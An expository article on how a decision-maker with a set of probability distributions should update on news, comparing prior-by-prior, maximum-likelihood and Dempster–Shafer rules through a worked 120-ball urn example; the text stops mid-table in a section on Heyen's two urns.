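# Updating ambiguous beliefs, and the infra-Bayesian rule that keeps the value of unrealised branches

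## Beliefs given by many probabilities, and what an update should do

In decision theory, an update is the change in an agent's beliefs and preferences when it learns that some event has happened. In the standard theory, the agent has one probability distribution over the possible states of the world, picks the option with the highest expected utility, and conditions its distribution by Bayes' rule when it learns something new. Often, though, the agent has too little information to single out one distribution. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and since the 1980s they have modelled it by giving the agent a set of distributions, sometimes with a penalty on each.

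Bayes' rule alone does not determine how to update a set of probability distributions. The agent could condition every distribution on the observed event, discard some before conditioning the rest, or let the update depend on what it would have received had the event not happened. These procedures all lead to the same choices when the set contains only one distribution, but they can lead to different choices when it contains several, and the agent may then abandon a plan it judged best before the update. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that uses such sets, has an update rule that keeps the utility of the branches ruled out by the observed event.

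### Acts, priors and the maxmin rule

An act is a function from states of the world to utilities, here between 0 and 1. (In much of the literature, acts yield consequences or lotteries, and a utility function is applied afterwards, but this difference doesn't affect anything below.) An event is a set of states. Gluing acts $f$ and $g$ along an event $E$ gives the act $f_E g$, which equals $f$ on $E$ and $g$ elsewhere. This is the natural way to write a plan, since $f$ is then what the agent will do if $E$ happens and $g$ is what it gets otherwise. Acts can also be mixed. An equal mixture of $f$ and $g$ gives the average of their utilities in every state.

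The best-known model of choice under ambiguity is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989. The agent has a closed convex set $C$ of probability distributions, its prior set, and values an act by the lowest expected utility that any member gives it:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[f].$$

If $C$ has one member, this is ordinary expected utility. Making $C$ convex by adding averages of its priors does not change an act's minimum expected utility, because the act's expected utility under an average of two priors lies between its expected utilities under the two.

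Expected utility requires preferences to satisfy independence: if $f$ is better than $g$, then a mixture of $f$ with any other act $h$ is better than the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every state. A constant act cannot hedge anything, while another act may pay off in just the states where $f$ does badly. They add uncertainty aversion, which says that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions of order, continuity and monotonicity, these hold exactly when some prior set represents the preferences by the formula above. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all acts.

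### An urn with 120 balls

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an example small enough to compute by hand. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone draws one ball. A triple lists what an act pays for black, red and yellow, in that order, so (1, 0, 0) is a bet on black.

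The agent's priors are the distributions (1/3, *a*, 2/3 − *a*) with *a* anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12, which corresponds to 30 to 50 red balls. The description of the urn allows any number from 0 to 80, so the narrower range is the agent's own judgement. The set is symmetric in red and yellow, since each colour's probability ranges from 1/4 to 5/12.

| Bet | Payoffs (black, red, yellow) | Expected utility | Where the minimum falls | Value |
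|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | any *a* | 1/3 |
| Red | (0, 1, 0) | *a* | *a* = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | any *a* | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − *a* | *a* = 5/12 | 7/12 |

So the agent would rather bet on black than on red, and rather bet on red-or-yellow than on black-or-yellow. Both times it chooses the bet whose chances it knows. The worst-case prior differs between the two comparisons. A bet on red does worst when there are few red balls, while a bet on black-or-yellow does worst when there are many, because that leaves fewer yellow ones.

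No single probability distribution produces this pair of choices. Preferring black to red requires p(black) > p(red). Preferring red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow requires p(red) + p(yellow) > p(black) + p(yellow), which reduces to p(red) > p(black). The two comparisons differ only in what yellow pays, 0 in one and 1 in the other, and under expected utility a payoff that both options share cannot affect the choice between them. L. J. Savage, whose axioms were the standard foundation for subjective probability, made this a postulate, the core of what he called the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to obey Savage's postulates. Savage himself made choices that violated them when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg held that no meaningful probabilities can be inferred from such choices,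 even approximately, although the behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, objected at the time with an example that uses a fair coin. Suppose heads gives the agent the bet on black and tails gives the bet on red-or-yellow. This package of the two preferred bets wins with chance one half whatever colour comes up. Now suppose heads gives the bet on red and tails gives the bet on black-or-yellow. This package of the two rejected bets has the same chance of winning, so the agent seems to prefer one package to another that is equivalent. A maxmin agent avoids this contradiction because it does not value a package by averaging the values of its parts. Red and black-or-yellow are worth 1/4 and 7/12 separately, which averages to 5/12, but the package is worth 1/2 because the prior that is worst for one bet is best for the other. This shows that the choices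 are consistent, but not that they are wise, and most economists still take expected utility with one prior as their standard of rational choice.

### Penalties instead of a boundary

A prior set draws a hard line: a distribution either counts in full or does not count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, axiomatised a softer model, in which every distribution $p$ is a candidate but carries a penalty $c(p)$:

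$$V(f) = \min_{p} \left\{ E_p[f] + c(p) \right\}.$$

The penalty $c$ ranges from 0 to infinity, is convex and lower semicontinuous (a weak form of continuity), and equals 0 for at least one distribution. The agent takes a distribution less seriously the more heavily it is penalised, and a heavily penalised distribution affects the value of an act only if the act would do very badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which $c$ is 0 on the prior set and infinite elsewhere, so the value of an act is its lowest expected utility over that set. Another special case is the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, common in macroeconomics, where the penalty grows with the relative entropy between $p$ and a reference distribution.

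With this extra freedom, an agent in the urn example can give the distribution (1/3, *a*, 2/3 − *a*) the penalty 3(*a* − 1/3)², for every *a* from 0 to 2/3, and give an infinite penalty to any distribution on which black does not have probability 1/3. For a bet on red, the agent minimises *a* + 3(*a* − 1/3)². The minimum is at *a* = 1/6 and equals 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4, the same as the maxmin value. The other three bets also keep their maxmin values of 1/3, 2/3 and 7/12, so these four bets cannot distinguish this agent from the maxmin agent.

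The two agents value the bet on red differently once its stakes are halved. The act (0, 1/2, 0) is worth 1/8 to the maxmin agent, half of what the full bet was worth. It is worth 7/48 to the penalised agent, a little more than half, because with less to lose that agent gives less weight to far-off distributions. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) describes the corresponding difference in the axioms. Maxmin preferences must rank two acts the same way after both are mixed with any constant at any weight. Under variational preferences, the ranking of the two mixtures need only stay the same when the constant changes and the weight does not.

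Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that when utilities are bounded, as they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the zero-or-infinity penalty is only the largest of several that represent the same maxmin preferences. For example, the distribution (1/3, 0, 2/3), which has no red balls, lies outside the prior set, and a penalty of 1/4 is enough to keep it from lowering any act's value. This is because moving from *a* = 1/4 to *a* = 0 lowers an act's expected payoff by at most 1/4 when payoffs are between 0 and 1. The infinite penalty is still more convenient, because the prior set can be read directly from it.

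### The ball is not yellow

Now someone tells the agent, after the draw but before the bet, whether the ball is yellow. The agent chooses between black and red only if it is not. Hanany and Klibanoff represent this as a pair of decision trees.

Both trees begin with a split between "yellow" and "not yellow". In one tree, the yellow branch ends at once with a payoff of 0. The "not yellow" branch leads to a choice between betting on black, which pays 1 for black and 0 for red, and betting on red, which pays the reverse. The other tree is the same except that its yellow branch pays 1. Hearing "not yellow" rules out the only branch where the trees differ, so the agent then faces the same choice in both, between payoffs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) over black and red.

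The news stage adds no new options for an agent planning before the draw. A plan for the choice node combines a bet on $E$, the event "not yellow", with the fixed yellow payoff. When yellow pays 0, the plans are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). When yellow pays 1, they are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These are the four bets in the table, with the same values, so the agent plans to bet on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 1. Tossing a coin between black and red would not improve either plan.

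### What an update might have to satisfy

Dynamic consistency is the requirement that a plan judged best beforehand is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. On the urn, an agent that hears "not yellow" must bet on black if yellow would have paid 0, and on red if yellow would have paid 1. Hanany and Klibanoff apply the requirement only to the plan the agent chose. If $g$ was best among the feasible acts, then after $E$ it must remain at least as good as every feasible act that agrees with $g$ off $E$. They limit the comparison to these acts because an agent that has spread a fixed budget over bets on several events will wish, once $E$ has happened, that it had put all the money on $E$, and this should not count as inconsistency.

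One argument for dynamic consistency is that without it, information can harm an agent. Suppose that yellow pays 1 and that the agent would switch to black on hearing "not yellow". Its prospect is then (1, 0, 1), worth 7/12, although (0, 1, 1), worth 2/3, was available. If the agent foresees the switch, it will give up as much as 1/12 of utility to fix its bet in advance or to avoid hearing the news.

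Consequentialism (here a condition on choice in decision trees, not the ethical doctrine) requires that the agent's choice at any point in the tree depend only on what can still happen from there. In Hanany and Klibanoff's terms, preferences after $E$ depend on the original preferences and on $E$, but not on payoffs in states outside $E$. Since the two trees are identical after "not yellow", the agent must ignore the yellow payoff and make the same choice in both, though consequentialism does not determine which choice. It also justifies the usual way of solving a decision tree, which is to solve the last choice as if it were the whole problem and then work backwards.

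*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) discusses a further requirement called closure, under which updated preferences should belong to the same class as the original ones. For the maxmin agent, preferences over bets on black and red after the news should again come from a minimum over some set of probabilities. The case for closure is partly practical, since a modeller wants to use one kind of model for the whole problem. It is also partly normative, since it would be odd if the axioms behind maxmin were appealing before the news but not afterwards. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* calls the same idea "sequential consistency", where an agent that has committed to a family of models must use that family throughout. Closure is always relative to a class. For example, an update that turns a maxmin preference into a variational preference that is not maxmin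 fails closure for the maxmin class but stays within the wider variational class.

For a single probability $p$ with $p(E) > 0$, Bayes' rule satisfies all of these requirements, and one line of algebra shows why. Write $E^c$ for the states outside $E$. The value of a glued act splits into two parts:

$$E_p[f_E g] = p(E)\,E_p[f \mid E] + p(E^c)\,E_p[g \mid E^c].$$

Plans that agree outside $E$ have the same right-hand term, so their ranking depends only on the conditional expectation of $f$, both before and after learning $E$. This gives dynamic consistency. The update also satisfies consequentialism, because the conditional expectation does not involve $g$, and closure, because conditioning a probability yields another probability.

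The prior with *a* = 1/4 gives black probability 1/3, red 1/4 and yellow 5/12. "Not yellow" then has probability 7/12, and conditioning on it gives 4/7 for black and 3/7 for red. When yellow pays 0, the plan to bet on black is worth 1/3 and the plan to bet on red is worth 1/4. When yellow pays 1, both plans gain 5/12, so they are worth 3/4 and 2/3. The agent plans to bet on black in both trees and still does so after learning "not yellow".

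Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2007 that, within expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent update rule whose result does not depend on the options on offer. Suppose that after learning "not yellow" the agent gave black a probability of 1/2, instead of the 4/7 that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose also that it can choose between a bet that pays 1 on black and a payment of 0.55 on "not yellow", both of which pay 0 on yellow. Before the news it would prefer the bet, worth 1/3, to the payment, worth about 0.32. Afterwards it would value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.55 instead.

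With a set of priors, the algebra still holds for each prior, but the minimum is taken over the sum of the two terms. A payoff outside $E$ can then change which prior is the worst, as the yellow payoff does in the urn, so it no longer cancels from the comparison. As a result, the requirements that Bayes' rule met together begin to conflict.

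## Prior-by-prior updating

The most direct way to apply Bayes' rule to a prior set is to condition every member on the observed event and discard none. Economists also call this full Bayesian updating, and statisticians call it the generalised Bayes rule. If every prior in $C$ gives $E$ a positive probability, the agent values an act after learning $E$ at

$$V_E(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[f \mid E].$$

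This is again a minimum over a closed convex set of probabilities, so the rule satisfies closure for the maxmin class. It also satisfies consequentialism, because the formula does not depend on the values of $f$ outside $E$, but it does not satisfy dynamic consistency.

In the urn example, a prior that gives red the probability *a* gives "not yellow" the probability 1/3 + *a*. The probability of black given "not yellow" is then (1/3)/(1/3 + *a*), which Hanany and Klibanoff find ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. Counting balls gives the same range, since 40 of the 70 to 90 balls that are not yellow are black. Red's range is 3/7 to 5/9. A bet on black is therefore worth 4/9 and a bet on red 3/7, so the agent bets on black in both trees. This matches its plan when yellow pays 0, but it had planned to bet on red when yellow pays 1.

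If the agent can choose between the two bets by tossing a fair coin, it abandons the other plan as well. The coin toss has an expected payoff of 1/2 whether the ball is black or red, so after the news it is worth 1/2, more than either bet. Before the news, the coin toss did not improve either plan.

The rule can overturn a plan only when the priors disagree about it. Any single prior ranks two plans that agree outside $E$ the same way before and after the news, so if every prior favours one plan, every updated prior does too. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, separate this unanimous ranking, which leaves many pairs of acts unranked, from the maxmin ranking that completes it. In the urn, priors with *a* below 1/3 favour black and those above 1/3 favour red, so the unanimous ranking doesn't order the two bets and the agent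 chooses by the worst case. A defender can fairly say that updating preserves every unanimous judgement, but the agent still has to choose a bet, and when yellow pays 1 it abandons the better plan.

### Why every prior is kept

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived the rule from axioms. The agent has one preference for each event it might learn. Each is a maxmin preference that does not depend on payoffs outside its event, and all of them rank constant acts the same way. Another axiom links the preference after learning $E$ to the original one. If $f$ is exactly as good as a constant $x$ after the agent learns $E$, then the act $f_E x$, which gives the payoffs of $f$ on $E$ and $x$ elsewhere, must be exactly as good as $x$ beforehand. The idea is that the agent should be equally pessimistic in both evaluations, giving the states in $E$ the same relative weights.

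Li (2022), in *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, uses the converse: if $f_E x$ is worth exactly $x$ beforehand, then $f$ is worth $x$ given $E$. The two versions lead to the same rule when every prior gives $E$ positive probability, because only one $x$ then makes $f_E x$ worth $x$. To find it, write out the value of the completed act:

$$V(f_E x) = \min_{p \in C} \left\{ p(E)\,E_p[f \mid E] + (1 - p(E))\,x \right\} = x + \min_{p \in C}\, p(E)\left(E_p[f \mid E] - x\right).$$

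This equals $x$ exactly when the last minimum is 0. Since $p(E)$ is positive, each term in that minimum has the same sign as its bracket. The minimum is therefore 0 only when the conditional expectation of $f$ is at least $x$ under every prior and equal to $x$ under at least one, so $x$ is the lowest conditional expectation over all the priors. The same holds for every act, and the values of all acts determine a maxmin agent's set of probabilities. The updated set must therefore consist of the Bayesian update of every prior in $C$.

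The urn example shows how dropping priors can violate the axiom. Suppose that on hearing "not yellow" the agent discards every prior with *a* above 1/3. The lowest remaining probability of black is then 1/2, so a bet on black is worth 1/2. But the act (1, 0, 1/2) was worth only 11/24 before the news, because the prior with 50 red balls still counted. By contrast, the act (1, 0, 4/9) was worth exactly 4/9. Pires proves the general case in the same way. If the agent leaves out any updated prior, some act is worth less under that prior than under every one the agent keeps, and the agent's preferences about that act violate the axiom.

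The axiom completes each act with a different constant, so it does not guarantee that the agent will follow its plan. Yellow pays 4/9 in the test for black and 3/7 in the test for red. In the decision trees, yellow pays the same amount whichever bet the agent chooses, but the axiom never compares two acts that pay the same on yellow.

The result also depends on every prior giving $E$ positive probability. Under a prior that gives $E$ probability 0, the act $f_E x$ has expected utility $x$ whatever $f$ is. Every $x$ up to the lowest conditional expectation then passes the test, so the axiom no longer determines a unique $x$. Pires can then show only that the updated set includes all the Bayesian updates, and it may include other probabilities.

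Pires concedes that the rule may look extreme, since it keeps priors that gave the observed event a very small probability. Pires argues that an agent cautious enough to use maxmin would reject a prior only if it was sure the prior was false. This fits the motive for maxmin but is not a full answer, because observing an event that a prior made very unlikely is some evidence against that prior, and caution alone does not explain why the agent should ignore that evidence.

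A second defence comes from betting. The condition on $x$ means that if the agent buys $f$ at price $x$, and gets its money back if $E$ fails, its lowest expected gain is 0. In the urn example, an agent that buys the bet on black for 4/9 gains 5/9 if the ball is black, loses 4/9 if it is red and breaks even if it is yellow. Under the prior with 50 red balls, the expected gain is 5/27 − 5/27 = 0. The agent will therefore pay the same price after the news as it would have accepted beforehand for a bet that is called off if the ball is yellow. Peter Walley built a general theory of coherent betting with sets of probabilities. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) note in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* that this theory justifies prior-by-prior updating and rules out softer rules that discard some priors.

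### The same rule with penalties

For variational preferences, Li applies the same condition with the penalty added. The act $f_E x$ is worth $x$ exactly when

$$\min_{p} \left\{ p(E)\left(E_p[f \mid E] - x\right) + c(p) \right\} = 0.$$

Dividing each term by its own positive $p(E)$ changes no signs, so the smallest term is still 0, and

$$x = \min_{p:\,p(E)>0} \left\{ E_p[f \mid E] + \frac{c(p)}{p(E)} \right\}.$$

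Several priors may lead to the same posterior $q$, the distribution that results from conditioning on $E$. They all give $f$ the same conditional expectation, so only the one with the smallest ratio matters. This gives the updated penalty:

$$c_E(q) = \min \left\{ \frac{c(p)}{p(E)} \; : \; p(\cdot \mid E) = q \right\}.$$

Li considers variational agents who rank constant acts the same way before and after the news, and proves that the condition holds exactly when their updated preferences are variational with this penalty. The theorem requires that an improvement in any state makes an act strictly better, which ensures that a distribution with zero penalty gives every event positive probability. It also assumes unbounded utility, which makes the penalty unique. The derivation itself uses a scale from 0 to 1.

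Dividing the penalty by $p(E)$ keeps it in proportion to the payoffs. Before $E$ is observed, payoffs on $E$ are weighted by $p(E)$, while the penalty counts in full. Afterwards those payoffs also count in full, so the penalty must grow by a factor of $1/p(E)$. If two distributions start with equal penalties, the one that made $E$ less likely ends up with the larger penalty.

The penalised agent from the urn example gives (1/3, *a*, 2/3 − *a*) the penalty 3(*a* − 1/3)². The distributions with 30 and 50 red balls both start with a penalty of 1/48. "Not yellow" has probability 7/12 under the first and 3/4 under the second, and dividing by these probabilities gives updated penalties of 1/28 and 1/36. If $q$ is the updated probability of black, the updated penalty is (1 − 2*q*)²/*q*. Minimising expected utility plus this penalty gives the bet on black a value of 2√5 − 4, about 0.472, and the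 bet on red a value of 2√3 − 3, about 0.464. This agent, too, bets on black in both trees and abandons its plan in the second.

Critics of prior-by-prior updating object that it treats all priors alike, however badly they predicted the event. Li replies that this may come from the maxmin form rather than the rule. Maxmin penalties are either 0 or infinite, so dividing them by $p(E)$ changes nothing, but it does change intermediate penalties according to how likely each distribution made the event. This answers only part of the objection, because a distribution with zero penalty keeps it even if it gave the event a one-in-a-million chance. The rule therefore discriminates only among distributions that the agent already doubted to some degree.

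With multiplier preferences, the formula leads back to ordinary Bayesian updating. Their penalty is $c(p) = \theta R(p \| r)$, where $r$ is the reference distribution, $\theta$ is a positive number and $R$ is relative entropy, the sum over states of $p(s)\ln(p(s)/r(s))$. Writing $p_E$ for $p$ conditioned on $E$, relative entropy splits as follows:

$$R(p \| r) = p(E)\,R(p_E \| r_E) + p(E^c)\,R(p_{E^c} \| r_{E^c}) + D.$$

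Here $D = p(E)\ln\frac{p(E)}{r(E)} + p(E^c)\ln\frac{p(E^c)}{r(E^c)}$ measures how differently $p$ and $r$ divide probability between $E$ and its complement. Fixing the posterior $q$ determines $p_E$ and leaves the rest of $p$ free. The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero when $p(E) = r(E)$ and $p$ agrees with $r$ outside $E$. Dividing by $p(E)$ then cancels the factor on the first term, so the updated penalty is $\theta R(q \| r_E)$. This is the original penalty with the reference distribution updated by Bayes' rule and $\theta$ unchanged.

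Such an agent also keeps its plans. It values an act $f$ at $-\theta \ln E_r[e^{-f/\theta}]$. The expectation is a sum over states, so any payoffs that two plans share outside $E$ cancel when the plans are compared. For the same reason, the agent cannot prefer black to red when yellow pays 0 but red to black when yellow pays 1. With the reference distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it is indifferent between black and red in both trees, before and after the news.

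Li's paper appears still unpublished. The available version is a manuscript dated March 2022. In May 2026, Jian Li's author page on RePEc, an economics index, listed no journal version, but this is weak evidence because the page didn't list the manuscript either.

### Dilation

Under a single probability distribution, the probability of an event is an average of its conditional probabilities given each possible observation, so it cannot fall after all of them. With a set of priors, the event's lowest probability can fall and its highest can rise after every possible observation, which statisticians call dilation.

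A variation on the urn shows how it happens. Suppose the agent knows that the ball is not black. Conditioning each prior on this gives red a probability between 3/8 and 5/8, and yellow the remaining probability. Someone then tosses a fair coin, independently of the draw. The agent holds a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow.

| Probability of red | Chance of winning before the toss | After heads | After tails |
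|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Value to the agent | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Before the toss, every prior gives the bet a 1/2 chance of winning. Afterwards the chance ranges from 3/8 to 5/8 across the priors, whichever way the coin fell. Heads lowers the chance if there are few red balls and tails lowers it if there are many, so both results can't lower it under the same prior. But the agent takes the worst prior separately after each result, so it values the bet at 3/8 either way. If a buyer then offers 0.4 for the bet, the agent accepts and ends up with a certain 0.4 in place of a bet it valued at 0.5 before the toss.

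Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give a more extreme case. In a clinical trial, a fair draw assigns treatment I to one of two patients and treatment II to the other. Before the draw, the chance that the first patient improves more than the second is 1/2, by symmetry. Once the assignment is known, that chance can be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. This happens under either assignment, so learning the assignment seems worse than learning nothing.

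Gong and Meng attribute the problem to an incomplete model. The analyst knows the randomisation exactly but has not specified how treatment and improvement are related, so using any update rule means assuming something about that relation. They conclude that choosing a rule requires judgement and cannot be left to an automatic procedure.

There is a good case that the wider range is reasonable. The initial 1/2 came from the random assignment and reflected no knowledge of the treatments. Once the assignment is known, the question is which treatment works better, and the analyst never knew that. Likewise, in the urn version, the agent's view of the colours does not change. Before the toss, the coin hedged the bet against the unknown mix of colours, and seeing how it landed removes the hedge. But this argument supports the range of probabilities more than the choices based on it, because the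 agent that sells its bet for 0.4 could have known before the toss that it would do so.

### Learning from complete ignorance

The rule has another problem when the agent starts with no information. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, describes a venture capitalist who is considering a drug based on a new technology. She regards every chance of cure from 0 to 1 as possible. Early trials ought to influence her decision, but if she updates prior by prior, her range remains 0 to 1. Gong and Meng show that this happens however informative the data are.

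The reason is that complete ignorance admits priors that are almost impossible to move. Suppose the cure rate is either 1/4 or 3/4, and let *w* be the prior probability that it is 3/4. If 75 of 100 patients recover, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds *w*/(1 − *w*) by 3⁵⁰, which is about 7 × 10²³. Unless *w* is extremely small, this makes the higher rate practically certain. But if the set contains every *w* strictly between 0 and 1, the posterior probabilities still cover that whole range, because each of them comes from some sufficiently small *w*.

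Augustin and Schollmeyer reply that the rule is meant for focusing, not revision. Revision changes an agent's general knowledge in the light of evidence, while focusing applies unchanged general knowledge to the cases where the event holds. In the urn, the agent's general view is that there are 30 to 50 red balls. On hearing "not yellow", it keeps that view and asks what share of the non-yellow balls is black. On this reading, the agent fails to learn because the rule is being used for revision. That is a reasonable account of the rule, but it does not help the investor, who needs to revise her view of the drug.

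Their practical remedy is to exclude extreme priors from the start. In the two-rate example, if *w* must be at least one in a million, every prior gives the higher cure rate a probability within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1 after the trial. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which Augustin and Schollmeyer recommend for data that fall into categories, follows the same idea. Each of its priors carries as much weight as a fixed number of imaginary patients, and the priors differ only in how many of those patients recovered. With two imaginary patients, the chance that the next real patient recovers still starts anywhere between 0 and 1. After 75 of 100 real patients recover, it lies between 75/102 and 77/102, or about 0.735 to 0.755.

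So the rule allows learning from a state very close to ignorance, provided that no prior takes too much evidence to shift. But the number of imaginary patients is an extra assumption, and someone who knows nothing about the drug has no obvious basis for choosing that number.

*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes two models of repeated learning that reach a similarly favourable result, one by Marinacci (2002) and one by Epstein and Schneider (2007). In both, an agent that keeps sampling from one urn eventually loses its ambiguity and learns the truth. But Epstein and Schneider's model only partly supports prior-by-prior updating, because it also removes priors from the set in response to evidence. Li notes that it updates only the priors that gave the observed event a probability above a certain threshold.

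## Maximum-likelihood updating and rules in between

An agent that updates prior by prior uses news to rule out states, but not to judge its priors. Maximum-likelihood updating goes to the other extreme. The agent keeps only the priors that gave the observed event its highest probability, and applies Bayes' rule to those:

$$V_E(f) = \min_{p \in C^*(E)} E_p[f \mid E], \qquad C^*(E) = \arg\max_{p \in C} p(E).$$

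In the urn example, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + *a*, which is highest at *a* = 5/12. The rule therefore keeps only the prior with 50 red balls, and conditioning it on the news gives black 4/9 and red 5/9. The agent then bets on red in both trees. That was its plan when yellow pays 1, but when yellow pays 0 it had planned to bet on black. Prior-by-prior updating instead overturned the plan for when yellow pays 1. An agent that foresees the switch expects to end up with (0, 1, 0), worth 1/4, instead of (1, 0, 0), worth 1/3, so it would again pay up to 1/12 to fix its bet in advance.

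The rule satisfies closure and consequentialism for the same reasons as prior-by-prior updating.

The agent concludes a lot from one draw. The probability of "not yellow" was 3/4 under the prior with 50 red balls and 7/12 under the prior with 30, a ratio of only 9 to 7. A Bayesian who started with even odds between those two urns would now assign the first a probability of 9/16, whereas the maximum-likelihood agent treats it as certain. The rule looks more natural after a long run of observations, when likelihoods differ by enormous factors. Statisticians routinely use maximum likelihood to estimate unknown quantities in such cases, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, presented their axioms for the rule partly as a foundation for classical statistics.

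### Capacities and the Dempster–Shafer rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper also connects the rule to capacities, another way of modelling ambiguity. A capacity $\nu$ gives each event a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and never gives an event a lower number than any event it contains. Unlike a probability, it need not be additive. The lowest probabilities in the urn example form a capacity: 1/3 for black, 1/4 each for red and yellow, 2/3 for red-or-yellow, and 7/12 for each of the other two pairs. The values for red and yellow sum to 1/2, less than the 2/3 for red-or-yellow, because the agent knows how many balls are red or yellow in total but not exactly how many are of each colour.

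An agent whose beliefs are a capacity evaluates acts by the Choquet integral, which adds up the payoffs, weighting each payoff $u$ by the capacity of "the act yields at least $u$" minus the capacity of "the act yields more than $u$". For example, the act (0, 1, 1/2) is worth 1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/4) = 11/24. The maxmin agent gives it the same value, using the prior with 30 red balls.

Capacities have several update rules of their own. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, compare three, all of which reduce to Bayes' rule when the capacity is additive. The best known is the Dempster–Shafer rule:

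$$\nu_E(A) = \frac{\nu(A \cup E^c) - \nu(E^c)}{1 - \nu(E^c)}.$$

After "not yellow", this gives black (7/12 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 4/9 and red (2/3 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 5/9, as maximum-likelihood updating did. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the two rules coincide for every agent that both theories can describe. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) states the condition that the prior set must be the core of a convex capacity $\nu$. The core of $\nu$ is the set of probabilities $p$ with $p(A) \ge \nu(A)$ for every event $A$, and $\nu$ is convex when $\nu(A \cup B) + \nu(A \cap B) \ge \nu(A) + \nu(B)$ for all events $A$ and $B$. The urn's capacity is convex and its core is the agent's prior set.

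The agreement has a short proof when there are finitely many states. If $\nu$ is convex, then for any chain of events, each contained in the next, some prior in the core gives all of them their lowest probabilities. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps the priors that give $E$ its highest probability, $1 - \nu(E^c)$, and therefore give $E^c$ its lowest, $\nu(E^c)$. Each of these priors $p$ gives $A \cap E$ the probability $p(A \cup E^c) - \nu(E^c)$. Since $E^c \subseteq A \cup E^c$ is a chain, one of them also gives $A \cup E^c$ its lowest probability, so the lowest probability they give $A \cap E$ is $\nu(A \cup E^c) - \nu(E^c)$. Dividing by $1 - \nu(E^c)$ gives the Dempster–Shafer formula. For acts with several payoffs, the same argument works on a longer chain of events of the form "the act pays at least $u$, or $E$ fails". Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity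 of the Core*, also give a simple proof for belief functions, a special kind of convex capacity.

Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, gives a prior set that fails this condition, and on it the two rules disagree. With the states read as colours, the set consists of all averages of three priors: one split equally between black and yellow, one split equally between red and yellow, and a uniform one that gives each colour 1/3. On learning "not yellow", maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the uniform prior, which makes that event most likely, and so gives black 1/2. The Dempster–Shafer rule uses the lowest probabilities over the set, which are 1/3 for yellow and 1/2 for black-or-yellow, and gives black (1/2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/4. The rules disagree because the capacity's core is larger than the prior set. For instance, the core contains the prior with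 black 1/6, red 1/2 and yellow 1/3, which makes "not yellow" just as likely as the uniform prior does and gives black 1/4 after updating.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom for the Dempster–Shafer rule assumes that the agent would have received the best possible payoff if $E$ had not occurred, which makes the rule pessimistic. This suits a maxmin agent, but Eichberger and colleagues show that it is less suitable for agents that put part of their weight on one probability distribution and divide the rest between the best and worst outcomes. However the remaining weight was divided before the update, the Dempster–Shafer rule moves all of it to the worst outcome, so information about the world changes the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

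### Heyen's two urns

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, argues that the rule can also turn caution into its opposite. Two urns each hold a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. In one urn, a fair coin decided the third ball's colour. The agent knows nothing about how the colour was decided in the other, so its priors for that urn include every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black. Someone draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. The agent can now bet 1 on black in the next draw from either urn.

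Heyen uses a milder form of the rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had suggested and which Epstein and Schneider use in their 2007 model of learning. The agent keeps every prior whose likelihood is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the highest:

$$C_\tau(E) = \left\{ p \in C : p(E) \ge \tau \max_{q \in C} q(E) \right\}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ the rule is strict maximum likelihood. Heyen sets $\tau$ to 4/5. A black draw from the ambiguous urn has probability at most 2/3, so the agent keeps the priors that gave it at least 8/15. Those priors gave "the third ball is black" a probability of at least 3/5, which Bayes' rule raises to at least 3/4. The bet is then worth 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12.

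| Bet on black | Value before any draw | Value after one black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Urn with the coin | 1/2 | 5/9 |
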